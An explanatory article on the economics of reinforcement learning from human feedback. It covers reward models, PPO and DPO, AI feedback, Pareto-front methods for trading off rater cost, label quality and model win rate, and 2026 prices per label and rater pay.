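# Balancing rater cost, feedback quality and model capability in reinforcement learning from human feedback

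## How human feedback trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of what it writes. Before this, in a phase called pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of writing to estimate which word or fragment of a word (a token) comes next. Pretraining gives the model wide knowledge but does not teach it to favour answers that serve the user. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) call this an objective mismatch in *RLHF Deciphered*, and point out that developers often cannot fix it by writing the user's goal as a formula. For example, nobody has a formula for whether a joke is funny, but most people can read two jokes and say which they prefer.

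Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgements to train a language model. Raters, usually contractors, supply these judgements. In the standard version, raters first write example answers, which the model learns to imitate. Raters then compare the model's own answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers the raters prefer. Finally, the developers train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

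### Beginnings in games and simulated robots

Reinforcement learning from human feedback took its present form before anyone applied it to chatbots. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. The programs of the 2010s needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than a person could score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge less than 1% of the program's behaviour and trained a reward model on those judgements to score the rest. A rater watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one.

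With 700 comparisons per task, the programs came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500 comparisons per game on seven Atari games, some programs matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning, but the one playing Qbert never cleared the first level. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward formula, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Raters spent an average of three to five seconds on each comparison and between 30 minutes and five hours on each experiment.

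In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and, at the US minimum wage, about $36 in labour for some 5,000 comparisons. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would soon stop being worthwhile, because computing already cost about as much as labour. This conclusion applied to clips that a non-expert could judge in four seconds.

The team also made an early measurement of the effect of rater error by repeating the experiments with simulated raters who always chose the clip with the higher true score. On the robotics tasks, human comparisons were usually 50% to 100% as useful as error-free ones. On most of the games, human comparisons often worked about as well as 40% fewer error-free ones. A developer can therefore make up for some error by buying more comparisons, at least on tasks this simple.

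### From demonstrations to a reward model

OpenAI's InstructGPT applied the whole sequence to a general-purpose language model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a pretrained model, and hired about 40 contractors. The first training set had roughly 13,000 prompts, each paired with a demonstration, which is a response for the model to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning continues the model's training on these examples, token by token.

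Demonstrations are slow to produce, and a model that copies them gets no direct information about what made them good. Comparisons reduce both problems. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert argues that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model generates several responses to one prompt and a rater says which are better. The InstructGPT team did this for about 33,000 prompts and, to save time, asked raters to rank between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Because pairs from the same ranking are correlated, the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them together as independent examples, meaning it memorised its training data and predicted new choices less accurately. The team therefore processed all the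 pairs from a prompt as one unit.

A reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the predicted reward. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects that number to the raters' choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

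Suppose r(A) is 3 and r(B) is 2. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer A about 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Rewards of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, because the prediction depends only on the difference. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo scores predicts how often one beats the other.

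Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, where the model gave A a probability of 73%, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. An unexpected label therefore changes the model more than an expected one, which is a problem when the rater misclicked. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

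The InstructGPT paper also reports a figure of about 73%, but it is the rate at which two raters agreed with each other. If two independent raters each prefer A with probability 0.73, they agree only about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²).

### Training the policy against the reward model

In the third stage, the language model becomes the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. Raters take no part in this loop, and the InstructGPT team ran it on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

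Developers do not maximise the reward alone. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

reward − β × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drift. If β is 0.1 and training has made a response four times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

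The penalty is needed because the reward model has learned only from the kinds of response that raters saw. Chaudhari and colleagues stress that limited feedback makes it score unfamiliar text wrongly. Without the penalty, the policy will start to produce such text, and the result is overoptimisation, in which predicted reward rises while true quality falls. The penalty also keeps the policy from settling on a single high-scoring answer.

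The other remedy is to collect new comparisons during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, the program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) used a training objective that accounts for how the comparisons depend on the current policy, and needed up to 63% fewer samples on simulated robot tasks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production training of language models as a continuing process in which developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. Developers have to keep paying raters because labels become outdated as the policy changes.

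### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to leave out the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the objective above, reward minus penalty, has an exact solution. The best possible policy takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solved for the reward, this becomes

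reward = β × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term takes a great deal of computation to calculate. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. The resulting formula for the rater's choice depends only on the policy and the starting model, which lets developers train the policy directly on the comparisons.

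If β = 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of response A and halved that of B, the implied difference in reward is 0.5 × (ln 2 − ln ½), or about 0.69, and the implied chance that a rater prefers A is two in three. If the rater did choose A, the next update raises the probability of A and lowers that of B a little more. Updates shrink as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the computation needed for a separate reward model and for generating responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues found that it matched or outperformed PPO in summarisation and single-turn dialogue, in tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO does not reduce the cost of raters, because it still needs their comparisons, and it trains the policy directly on those comparisons, including any errors.

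### AI feedback

A language model can also replace the rater by producing the comparisons or scores itself, which are then called AI feedback. Anthropic introduced the term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" in 2022 with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model reads a prompt, two responses and a principle from a written list, then selects the response that fits the principle better. The rest of the pipeline can stay the same.

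AI feedback is attractive because it costs much less than human feedback. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the 2026 cost of a human comparison at $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and that of an AI comparison at less than one cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. Random errors tend to cancel out over many labels, but consistent biases do not. If a judge always favours longer answers, the policy will learn to write longer answers, however many labels the developer collects.

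### Where the money goes

Writing demonstrations takes the most thought per item, since each one has to be good enough to copy. Comparing outputs takes less thought per item but involves many more items. One human comparison for each of 33,000 prompts would cost $33,000 at Lambert's lower figure of $1 each and $330,000 at $10 each, while AI feedback would cost under $330. At minimum wage, Christiano's raters cost less than one cent per comparison. Most of the increase since then comes from what raters now have to read and know.

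The cost of checking feedback is easy to overlook. The InstructGPT team screened its contractors with a test, trained them, wrote detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. It then paid raters again to evaluate the finished models. Even so, most of its comparisons had only one labeller, "for cost reasons". In a lecture, Lambert says a typical contract for human data is worth about $500,000, and that much of the first batches is thrown out while the buyer and vendor work out what they want.

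Fine-tuning InstructGPT took much less computing than pretraining GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning of the largest model and 60 for reinforcement learning, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used for pretraining. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second.) Raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The team concluded that, for its customers' tasks at that time, additional fine-tuning was more cost-effective than a larger model.

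### Why cost, quality and capability pull apart

Rater cost is what the developer pays people to judge responses. Feedback quality is how reliably those judgements identify the better response, and model capability is how well the model performs after training. A developer wants low cost, high quality and high capability, but improving one usually worsens another. The Pareto front is the set of compromises in which none of the three can be improved without worsening another.

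Hiring more raters or collecting more judgements per item costs more. Cheaper raters tend to make more errors because they have less time, training or knowledge of the subject, although the errors can be hard to see. Ouyang and colleagues found that their screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while raters hired without the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. Raters who share a shortcut, such as preferring the more confident answer, will also agree often, so the lower agreement among screened raters is weak evidence that screening did harm.

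A more capable model makes the problem worse because its answers are harder to judge. Some are beyond the rater's expertise, and the InstructGPT team generally told its raters to skip those. Others are hard to compare because they are close in quality. Suppose the typical difference in reward between two responses falls from 1 to 0.2 as the model improves. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the share of raters who prefer the better response falls from 73% to 55%, and it takes roughly 27 times as many independent votes to identify which one raters favour with the same confidence.

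The formula also treats a difficult comparison and an unimportant one the same way, as a small difference in reward. If one of two long proofs contains a fatal error and most raters miss it, their votes split almost evenly, and the reward model learns that the proofs are about equally good. More votes from the same raters would not correct this estimate.

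## Stating the choice as a problem with several objectives

To balance cost, feedback quality and model capability, a developer has to choose a whole plan. The plan fixes the number of items to label (n), the number of labels per item (k), the type of rater, the share of items that an AI labels (s), the rule for selecting items, and the size and training of the models. If x stands for all of these decisions together, each plan has three results:

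- C(x), the total cost in dollars
- Q(x), the label quality, meaning the probability that a label identifies the better response
- W(x), the policy quality, measured here as a win rate against a fixed reference

The problem is to minimise C(x) while maximising Q(x) and W(x), over all the plans that the developer could carry out.

Only the cost has a simple formula. If a human label costs h and an AI label costs a, then

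C = n × ((1 − s) × k × h + s × a) + computing + screening, training and evaluation

Suppose a developer wants labels for 20,000 comparisons. An AI labels half of them at one cent each, and two human raters label each of the rest at $1 per label. The human labels cost $20,000 and the AI labels $100. Adding a third rater per item would cost another $10,000, while having the AI label everything would cost $200 in total.

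Nobody can calculate Q and W this way. The developer can estimate Q by having experts recheck a sample of labels. Finding W requires training a model and testing it, so most developers will know W for only a few plans.

Label quality is worth keeping as an objective alongside cost and win rate, even though it matters mainly because it affects the policy. Developers reuse labels, for example to train later reward models. Also, if the raters who measure the win rate miss the same errors as the raters who supplied the labels, the win rate will overstate the model's quality.

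### Dominance and the Pareto front

Plan x dominates plan y if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

C(x) ≤ C(y), Q(x) ≥ Q(y) and W(x) ≥ W(y), with at least one strict inequality

The Pareto front is the set of plans that no other available plan dominates. Here are four invented plans, compared only on cost and win rate.

| Plan | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10k | 60% |
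| B | $30k | 63% |
| C | $50k | 75% |
| D | $40k | 62% |

B dominates D because it costs less (30 < 40) and has a higher win rate (63 > 62). Among A, B and C, the more expensive plan always has the higher win rate, so none dominates another and all three are on the front. The developer can use dominance to rule out D, but not to choose among the other three.

Whether B dominates D depends on what the developer measures. If D's labels are right 85% of the time and B's only 75%, B no longer dominates D once label quality counts as an objective. A win rate from 500 prompts also has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a one-point gap could easily be due to chance, and D may be the better model.

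### Weighted sums

To choose a single plan, the developer has to combine the objectives somehow, which specialists call scalarisation. The most familiar method is a weighted sum. Suppose the developer values each percentage point of win rate at v thousand dollars and picks the plan with the highest v × W − C, with cost in thousands:

A: 60v − 10

B: 63v − 30

C: 75v − 50

B beats A only if 63v − 30 > 60v − 10, or v > 6.67. B beats C only if 63v − 30 > 75v − 50, or v < 1.67. No value of v satisfies both conditions. A developer who values a point of win rate at less than about $2,667 will choose A, and one who values it more will choose C. At the switching point, A and C both score 150, while B scores 138. Any pair of positive weights on win rate and cost is equivalent to some value of v, and putting all the weight on one objective gives A or C, so no weighted sum selects B.

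On a chart of win rate against cost, the straight line from A to C passes through 67.5% at $30k. B lies below that line, in a dent in the front. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, set out the general result. With positive weights, the best plan under a weighted sum is always on the front. The converse, that every plan on the front is best under some set of weights, holds only under a convexity condition, which roughly means that the front has no dents.

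De Weer and colleagues found that in the design of structures such as bridges, the front often consists of pieces of several separate curves, with dents and gaps between them. Spending on feedback could easily produce the same shape. Extra labels from generalist raters may bring smaller and smaller gains until the developer switches to experts or a larger model and starts on a new curve with a high fixed cost. B could be the end of one curve and C the start of the next.

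Whether missing B is a mistake depends on how often the developer makes the choice. A company with many similar projects could use A for half of them and C for the other half, for an average win rate of 67.5% at an average cost of $30k, which is better than using B every time. A developer with $40k to train a single model cannot split projects between A and C, so missing B is a mistake in that case.

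Weights are also hard to set. Ceyhan (2026) points out in *ParetoChat* that scales, units and non-linear trade-offs all affect which plan a given set of weights selects. Suppose the developer gives win rate and cost equal weight. With cost in thousands of dollars, plan A scores highest, at 60 − 10 = 50. With cost in tens of thousands, plan C scores highest, at 75 − 5 = 70.

### Budget constraints

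The developer can instead cap the cost and maximise the win rate:

maximise W(x) subject to C(x) ≤ $40k

C is excluded because it costs $50k. A, B and D satisfy the constraint, and B is the best of them because 63 > 62 > 60. Any cap from $30k up to just under $50k gives the same answer.

De Weer and colleagues explain that this method can reach every plan on the front, including those in dents, if the developer sets the caps to that plan's own values. One drawback in practice is that a cap below $10k rules out every plan and a cap above $50k has no effect. Another is that plans can tie. If a fifth plan cost $35k and also won 63%, the cap would not separate it from B, although B dominates it, so the developer should break ties by cost.

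The developer can also set a minimum quality and minimise cost. If the minimum win rate is 62%, the cheapest plan is again B, and if it is 70%, the cheapest is C.

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied this second form to labelling with three sources of labels: a fast language model, a slower reasoning model and people. Each item received an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. The fast model labelled items below a first threshold, the reasoning model labelled those between the first and second thresholds, and people labelled the rest. Raising either threshold saves money but increases the error rate. The aim was to find the cheapest pair of thresholds that kept the error rate below a limit.

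The difficulty is that the developer does not know the true error rate. HyPAC estimates it from a calibration set, part of which people label, and adds a safety margin:

estimated error + z × standard deviation / √m

Here m is the size of the calibration set, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Suppose people label the whole set and find an error rate of 3%, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.17. With 500 items the upper limit is 4.3%, so the thresholds meet a 5% target. With 100 items the upper limit is 5.8%, and the developer has to send more items to people even though the estimated error rate is the same.

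Zeng and colleagues cut the cost of labelling a set of mathematics problems by 78.5% compared with having people label everything, while keeping the error rate below 5%. Their method treats the human label as correct, which is reasonable for problems with known answers but much less so for comparisons between two responses, where people often disagree.

### Strict priority and targets

A developer may also rank the objectives, optimise the most important one, and use the next only to break ties. This method selects C if win rate comes first, whatever C costs, and A if cost comes first, so it never selects B.

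Under a strict order, the smallest gain on the first objective outweighs any loss on the second. A plan that cost $1 million and won 75.1% would beat C. Exact ties are also rare among measured win rates, so the lower objectives hardly ever matter. Developers who say quality comes first probably mean it must reach some minimum, which a constraint would express better.

Another option is to set a target for every objective and choose the plan whose worst shortfall is smallest. Take as the target the best value of each objective on the front, $10k and 75%, and measure the shortfalls as fractions of the front's range, which is $40k for cost and 15 points for win rate. A misses the win-rate target by the full range, so its worst shortfall is 1. C misses the cost target by the full range and also gets 1. B misses by 0.5 on cost and 0.8 on win rate, so its worst shortfall is 0.8, the smallest of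 the four. (D's is 0.87.)

This is an example of Pascoletti and Serafini's method. De Weer and colleagues compared it with weighted sums and constraints on structural design problems and found that it handled dents and gaps in the trade-off curve best. It also gives an answer when the target can't be reached, whereas the constraint method gives none when a cap can't be met.

Targets may be easier to state than weights, but someone still has to supply the numbers. Ceyhan used a language model to turn plain-language requests into weights, caps or targets. In simulations, the system needed fewer candidate solutions than older interactive methods but gave less consistent results. When Ceyhan applied it to assigning couriers to food orders, it sometimes misinterpreted the request, so users need to be able to see and correct the numbers it chooses.

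### Knee points and hypervolume

Some fronts have a knee point, a plan where a small improvement in any objective would require a large sacrifice in another. Such a plan appeals to people with very different priorities. Suppose a developer can score 60% for $10,000, 70% for $20,000 or 72% for $50,000. Compared with the $20,000 plan, the cheapest plan saves $10,000 but loses ten points, and the most expensive gains two points for another $30,000. Anyone who values a percentage point at between $1,000 and $15,000 will choose the $20,000 plan.

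B is in the middle of its front, but it is the opposite of a knee. Moving from B to A saves $20k and loses only three points, while moving from B to C costs $20k more and gains twelve points.

Giovannelli, Raimundo and Vicente (2025), in *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions*, note that the verbal definition of a knee is common but that no quantitative one is widely accepted. Some methods measure how sharply the front bends at each point. Others count how many sets of weights would select the point, or measure its distance from the line or surface that joins the extreme points. They warn that most of these methods can return a plan that is merely in the middle. They instead look for the point where the largest local trade-off is smallest, but this requires derivatives of the objectives, which a developer with four trained models does not have.

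Hypervolume measures a whole set of plans instead of a single one. It is the size of the region that the set dominates, up to a reference point that the analyst chooses. If the reference point is a cost of $60k and a win rate of 50%, the calculation for the example is:

- from $10k to $30k, A is the best affordable plan, 10 points above the reference: 20 × 10 = 200
- from $30k to $50k, B is best, 13 points above: 20 × 13 = 260
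- from $50k to $60k, C is best, 25 points above: 10 × 25 = 250

The total is 710. Without B it would be 650, so B adds 60, although no weighted sum would select it. D adds nothing.

*The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) attributes the measure's popularity to a property known only in hypervolume-based measures: if one set of plans dominates another, the dominating set always has the larger hypervolume. This makes the measure useful for comparing two labelling methods, each tried at several budgets. The choice of reference point still affects the result. With a cost limit of $60k, removing A would reduce the total hypervolume by 200 and removing C would reduce it by 120. With a limit of $100k, removing C would reduce it by 600.

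### A front measured from pilot data

*CoAnnotating* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) treats labelling as a problem with two objectives, maximising annotation quality and minimising its cost. The main decision is what share of the items ChatGPT should label instead of people. The tasks are text classification, such as sorting news by topic or deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.

Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT to label each item using seven differently worded prompts, then measured how much the answers varied using entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree. For a question with two possible answers, a split of six to one gives an entropy of 0.41 and a split of four to three gives 0.68. ChatGPT labelled the items with the lowest entropy, and people labelled the others. The researchers then trained the same small classifier on each mixture of labels and used its test score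 to measure annotation quality.

The scores below are out of 100, with every category counting equally.

| Share labelled by ChatGPT | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 88.2 | 88.4 | 88.2 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 82.6 |
| Attitudes to abortion in tweets | 60.2 | 58.2 | 55.1 | 56.8 | 54.7 | 53.6 |

For news topics, having people label everything is not on the Pareto front, because giving ChatGPT 40% of the items produced the same score for less money. Li and colleagues estimate that a developer could save about 33% on this dataset without falling below the all-human score. For the tweets, every mixture scored lower than human labels alone, so the developer has to decide how much quality to give up to save money. The 60% mixture dominates the 40% one, though the 1.7-point difference in their scores may be noise.

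The score depended on which news items ChatGPT labelled as well as how many. It was 79.8 when ChatGPT labelled a random 60% and 87.4 when it labelled the 60% with the lowest entropy. Asking ChatGPT how confident it was worked less well, because it reported a confidence of at least 0.8 on 94% of the items.

Li and colleagues suggest that developers run this comparison on a pilot sample, draw the front by interpolating between the tested mixtures, and use it to choose a share for the rest of the data. Their samples had about 1,000 items. The pilot adds cost because people have to label all of it to provide the 0% result. Interpolation also assumes that the results for untested mixtures fall between those for the tested ones, and the uneven scores for the tweets give some reason to doubt this.

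Li and colleagues combine two of the three objectives listed at the start of this section, because they judge the labels by the model trained on them. They also treat human labels as correct, so ChatGPT could never score better than a person. Where the original datasets gave no labelling cost, they assumed five annotators per item at $15 an hour, and the savings would be smaller with fewer annotators. The labels were categories for a classifier, so we can learn little from the percentages about comparisons used to train a policy.

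### Choosing questions by information per dollar

Instead of drawing the front first, a developer can decide step by step what to buy next. Burnat (2026), in *QUIVER*, did this for problems in which a decision-maker has to choose among designs but has not stated how much each objective matters. At each step the program could do one of three things. It could test another design, at a cost of 5 units. It could ask the decision-maker which of two designs is better, at a cost of 1. Or it could ask how much one objective would have to change for the two designs to be equally good, at a cost of 1.15. It chose the action with the highest

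expected improvement / cost

For the questions, improvement meant the expected reduction in uncertainty about the decision-maker's priorities. The adjustment question is therefore worth asking only if

information from adjustment / information from comparison > cost of adjustment / cost of comparison

At Burnat's prices, an adjustment question has to be at least 15% more informative than a comparison to justify its higher cost. If a comparison is expected to yield 0.20 units of information and an adjustment 0.22, the adjustment yields only 0.19 per unit of cost, so the program selects the comparison. If the adjustment is expected to yield 0.30, it yields 0.26 per unit of cost and is the better choice. The 15% figure comes from an experiment in which 83 roofing professionals answered both kinds of question.

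Burnat tested the method on standard mathematical benchmarks with simulated decision-makers. On the hardest benchmark, the final choice fell short of the best possible one by 2.82 on average, against 3.77 to 3.90 for simpler strategies. The improvement is about 25%, but it comes from five runs whose results varied widely (the standard deviation was 1.4). As expected, adjustments made up more of the questions on the hardest benchmark (35%) than on an easy one (20%), and their share fell as Burnat raised their price.

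In these tests about 92% of the budget went to testing designs, so the choice between types of question affected only a small part of the spending. QUIVER also assumes that the decision-maker's preferences follow a weighted sum, so, as Burnat acknowledges, it can miss a preferred design that lies in a dent, as the weighted sum missed B.

Burnat suggests that the same rule could reduce labelling budgets in RLHF, perhaps by using more expensive questions late in training, when responses are close in quality. The paper did not test this. Applying the rule to RLHF is also not straightforward, because QUIVER's questions are about one decision-maker's priorities, whereas RLHF raters compare responses and disagree with each other.

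### What a fixed budget leaves out

Much of the research on feedback fixes a budget and maximises one quantity. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, divide a fixed annotation budget between true labels and people's preferences over AI outputs to make a statistical estimate as precise as possible. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) divides a dollar budget between demonstrations and comparisons. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) has people label a limited number of comparisons and an AI label the rest, to maximise welfare across different kinds of user. The same paper describes hybrid preference routing, which picks the mix of human and AI labels predicted to produce the best reward model.

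Fixing the budget is a sensible way to solve the problem and can find plans that a weighted sum would miss, but it gives only one point on the front. In the four-plan example, a developer with a $40k cap learns that B is the best plan, with a 63% win rate, but not that B leaves $10k unspent or that raising the cap by $10k would raise the win rate to 75%. A manager who chose $40k because it was a round number would want to know both.

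Comparing methods at a single budget can also give a misleading ranking. If A and B use generalist raters and C uses experts, generalists will look better in a study at $40k, but experts will look better in a study at $50k.

Another problem is what counts towards the budget. A study that counts labels instead of dollars treats all labels as equally expensive, although a demonstration usually costs more than a comparison. A study that counts only annotation leaves out the costs of computing, screening and evaluation. The quantity a study maximises may also be a proxy for what the developer cares about, since a better reward model or a more precise estimate does not guarantee a better policy.

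Researchers can deal with much of this by solving the problem at several budgets and reporting every result. In the example, caps of $10k, $30k and $50k give A, B and C, which make up the entire front.

### Other Pareto fronts in RLHF

Papers on RLHF often use the word "Pareto" for trade-offs that do not involve the cost of feedback, such as those between several rewards. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that users differ in how much they value qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. It uses a separate reward model for each quality and trains a set of policies, each suited to a different balance of these qualities. A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy scores at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. This definition does not include the price or accuracy of the labels, so a policy can be on the front even if the developer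 could have produced an equally good one for half the money.

Weighted sums have the same weakness here. With equal weights, a response that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness gets the same total as one with the scores reversed, although they suit different users. Gu and colleagues therefore represent a user's preference as a direction on the chart of rewards and train on high-scoring examples that lie close to it. They also argue that on a front that curves inwards, a weighted sum will select only the extremes. This objection is stronger for individual responses than for policies. A policy that gives each of two extreme responses half the time has an average score halfway between theirs, which fills in the inward curve, but a user who wanted a balanced response still receives an extreme one.

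Other papers plot a front between reward and drift from the starting model. The usual training objective, reward minus β times the KL divergence, is a weighted sum of the two, and each value of β gives one point on the front. In principle, varying β can reach every point, because average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and the KL divergence is convex, so the front has no dents where a weighted sum would miss points. This guarantee is weaker in practice because training searches only the policies that a particular network can represent.

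He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, tried to improve this front. Standard PPO penalizes drift from the starting model and also limits how far each update can move the policy from its latest version. They argue that these two restrictions conflict more as training goes on, so they replaced them with a single penalty for moving away from a blend of the starting model and the latest policy. In a helpfulness test judged by a language model, their method had an 88% win rate over the starting model, compared with 81% for standard PPO. A version that also kept the limit on updates reached 90%.

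Moving along this front takes almost no extra rater time, because runs with different values of β can use the same comparisons and the same reward model. Developers limit drift mainly to prevent overoptimisation, and users do not care about it in itself. But a better training method does affect the spending decision. If it raises the win rate with the same labels and similar computing, every plan that uses it moves up on the chart of win rate against cost, and some plans that were on that chart's front may no longer be on it.

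## What a label costs, how good it is, and how many people should rate each item

The cost formula in the previous section used $1 for a human label and one cent for an AI label, which are realistic 2026 prices for a simple comparison. A comparison that only a lawyer can judge may cost more than $30. A developer also has to know how often labels are right, and whether to spend the next dollar on rating the same item again or on rating a new one.

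### Prices per comparison

Most published prices per label are estimates. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses $1.30, derived from a 2022 project in which Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 to try to draw harmful answers from a language model. Dividing $60,000 by the roughly 45,000 samples in the released dataset gives $1.33 each, and dividing it by the 39,000 reported in the 2022 paper gives $1.54. The true cost may have been higher, because $60,000 was a minimum. But choosing between two responses is less work than attacking a model in conversation, so a comparison label may cost less.

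*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a lower cost for its own labels, $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison. Each comparison took a rater between ten seconds and five minutes. Some of the researchers labelled without pay, so a company that hires all its raters would probably spend more.

Banerjee and colleagues calculated that AI labels cost $0.0102 per helpfulness comparison and $0.0194 per summarisation comparison at July 2026 prices. These figures include writing the prompts and responses, but judging accounted for about 99% of the cost because the LLM judged each pair 32 times. A single judgement of a helpfulness pair cost about $0.0003.

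Experts charge by the hour, and the median advertised rate for mathematics and science work open to US residents was $90 on 4 December 2026, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters in October were offering attorneys $400 an hour, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120.

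A comparison costs the rater's hourly rate times the minutes it takes, divided by 60. The table uses five minutes, the longest time in the Skywork project, and 30 minutes, an assumed time for harder material such as two long contracts or proofs.

| Who judges | Date of price | Price of one comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert, two short video clips | 2017 | under $0.01 |
| Crowdworker | 2022 | $1.30 to $1.54 |
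| Skywork's raters | 2025 | $0.10 to $0.70 |
| AI, 32 votes | July 2026 | $0.01 to $0.02 |
| Mathematics or science expert, $90 an hour | December 2026 | $7.50 (5 min) or $45 (30 min) |
| Software engineer, $120 an hour | October 2026 | $10 or $60 |
| Physicist, $170 an hour | October 2026 | $14 or $85 |
| Attorney, $400 an hour | October 2026 | $33 or $200 |

The expert rows use advertised pay, which may differ from what people receive, and they leave out the recruiting platform's fee. Rates also vary widely between platforms. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, AITraining.jobs lists a median of $300 an hour at one platform and $24 at another. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform advertises 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. The choice of supplier can therefore affect the bill as much as the choice of profession, although the rate card doesn't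 show whose labels are better.

### Costs that the price leaves out

Someone has to write the guidelines, train the raters and check their work. Liu and colleagues measured how much the guidelines and tools matter by having the same raters label three similar sets of comparisons. They then used each set to improve the same reward model, which started with an average benchmark score of 71.0. When raters saw only the conversation and the two responses, the score rose by 0.4 points. When they also saw notes on the type of task, the qualities to look for and how to judge that particular item, it rose by 1.1. With the full protocol, which required them to look up facts and let them consult AI models, it rose by 3.2. The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the 0.4-point gain may be noise, but the 3.2-point gain is too large to be noise.

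Checking can cost more than the labels. Suppose a developer pays $1.30 per label, has an expert recheck one label in ten at $7.50, and discards a fifth of the labels as unusable. The cost per usable label is

($1.30 + $0.75) / 0.8 = $2.56

which is nearly double the original price.

Collecting labels also takes time. Liu and colleagues had fewer than 20 raters, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week over about nine months. At that speed, one comparison for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 reward-model prompts would take 11 to 17 weeks, and some of the labels may be out of date by then. A developer can hire more raters to go faster, but has to train them.

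### What raters report about pay and time

The Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* and found a median wage of $15 an hour. At that wage a five-minute comparison costs $1.25, close to Banerjee's estimate for crowdworkers.

The hourly wage overstates what many of them earn. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, 26% spent more than eight, and only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone who works the median 29 paid hours and waits another eight unpaid earns $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. A quarter of the respondents relied on public assistance.

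More than half of the workers with a target time per task thought it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. The union campaigns on behalf of these workers, the sample is small, and many respondents do other work besides comparing responses. Still, too little time and inadequate training are plausible causes of bad labels, and a developer can fix both by spending more. If a buyer negotiates a lower price per label, workers may spend less time on each one.

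### Buying data by auction

An auction lets sellers reveal their own prices. In a second-price (Vickrey) auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, because their bid determines whether they win but not what they pay.

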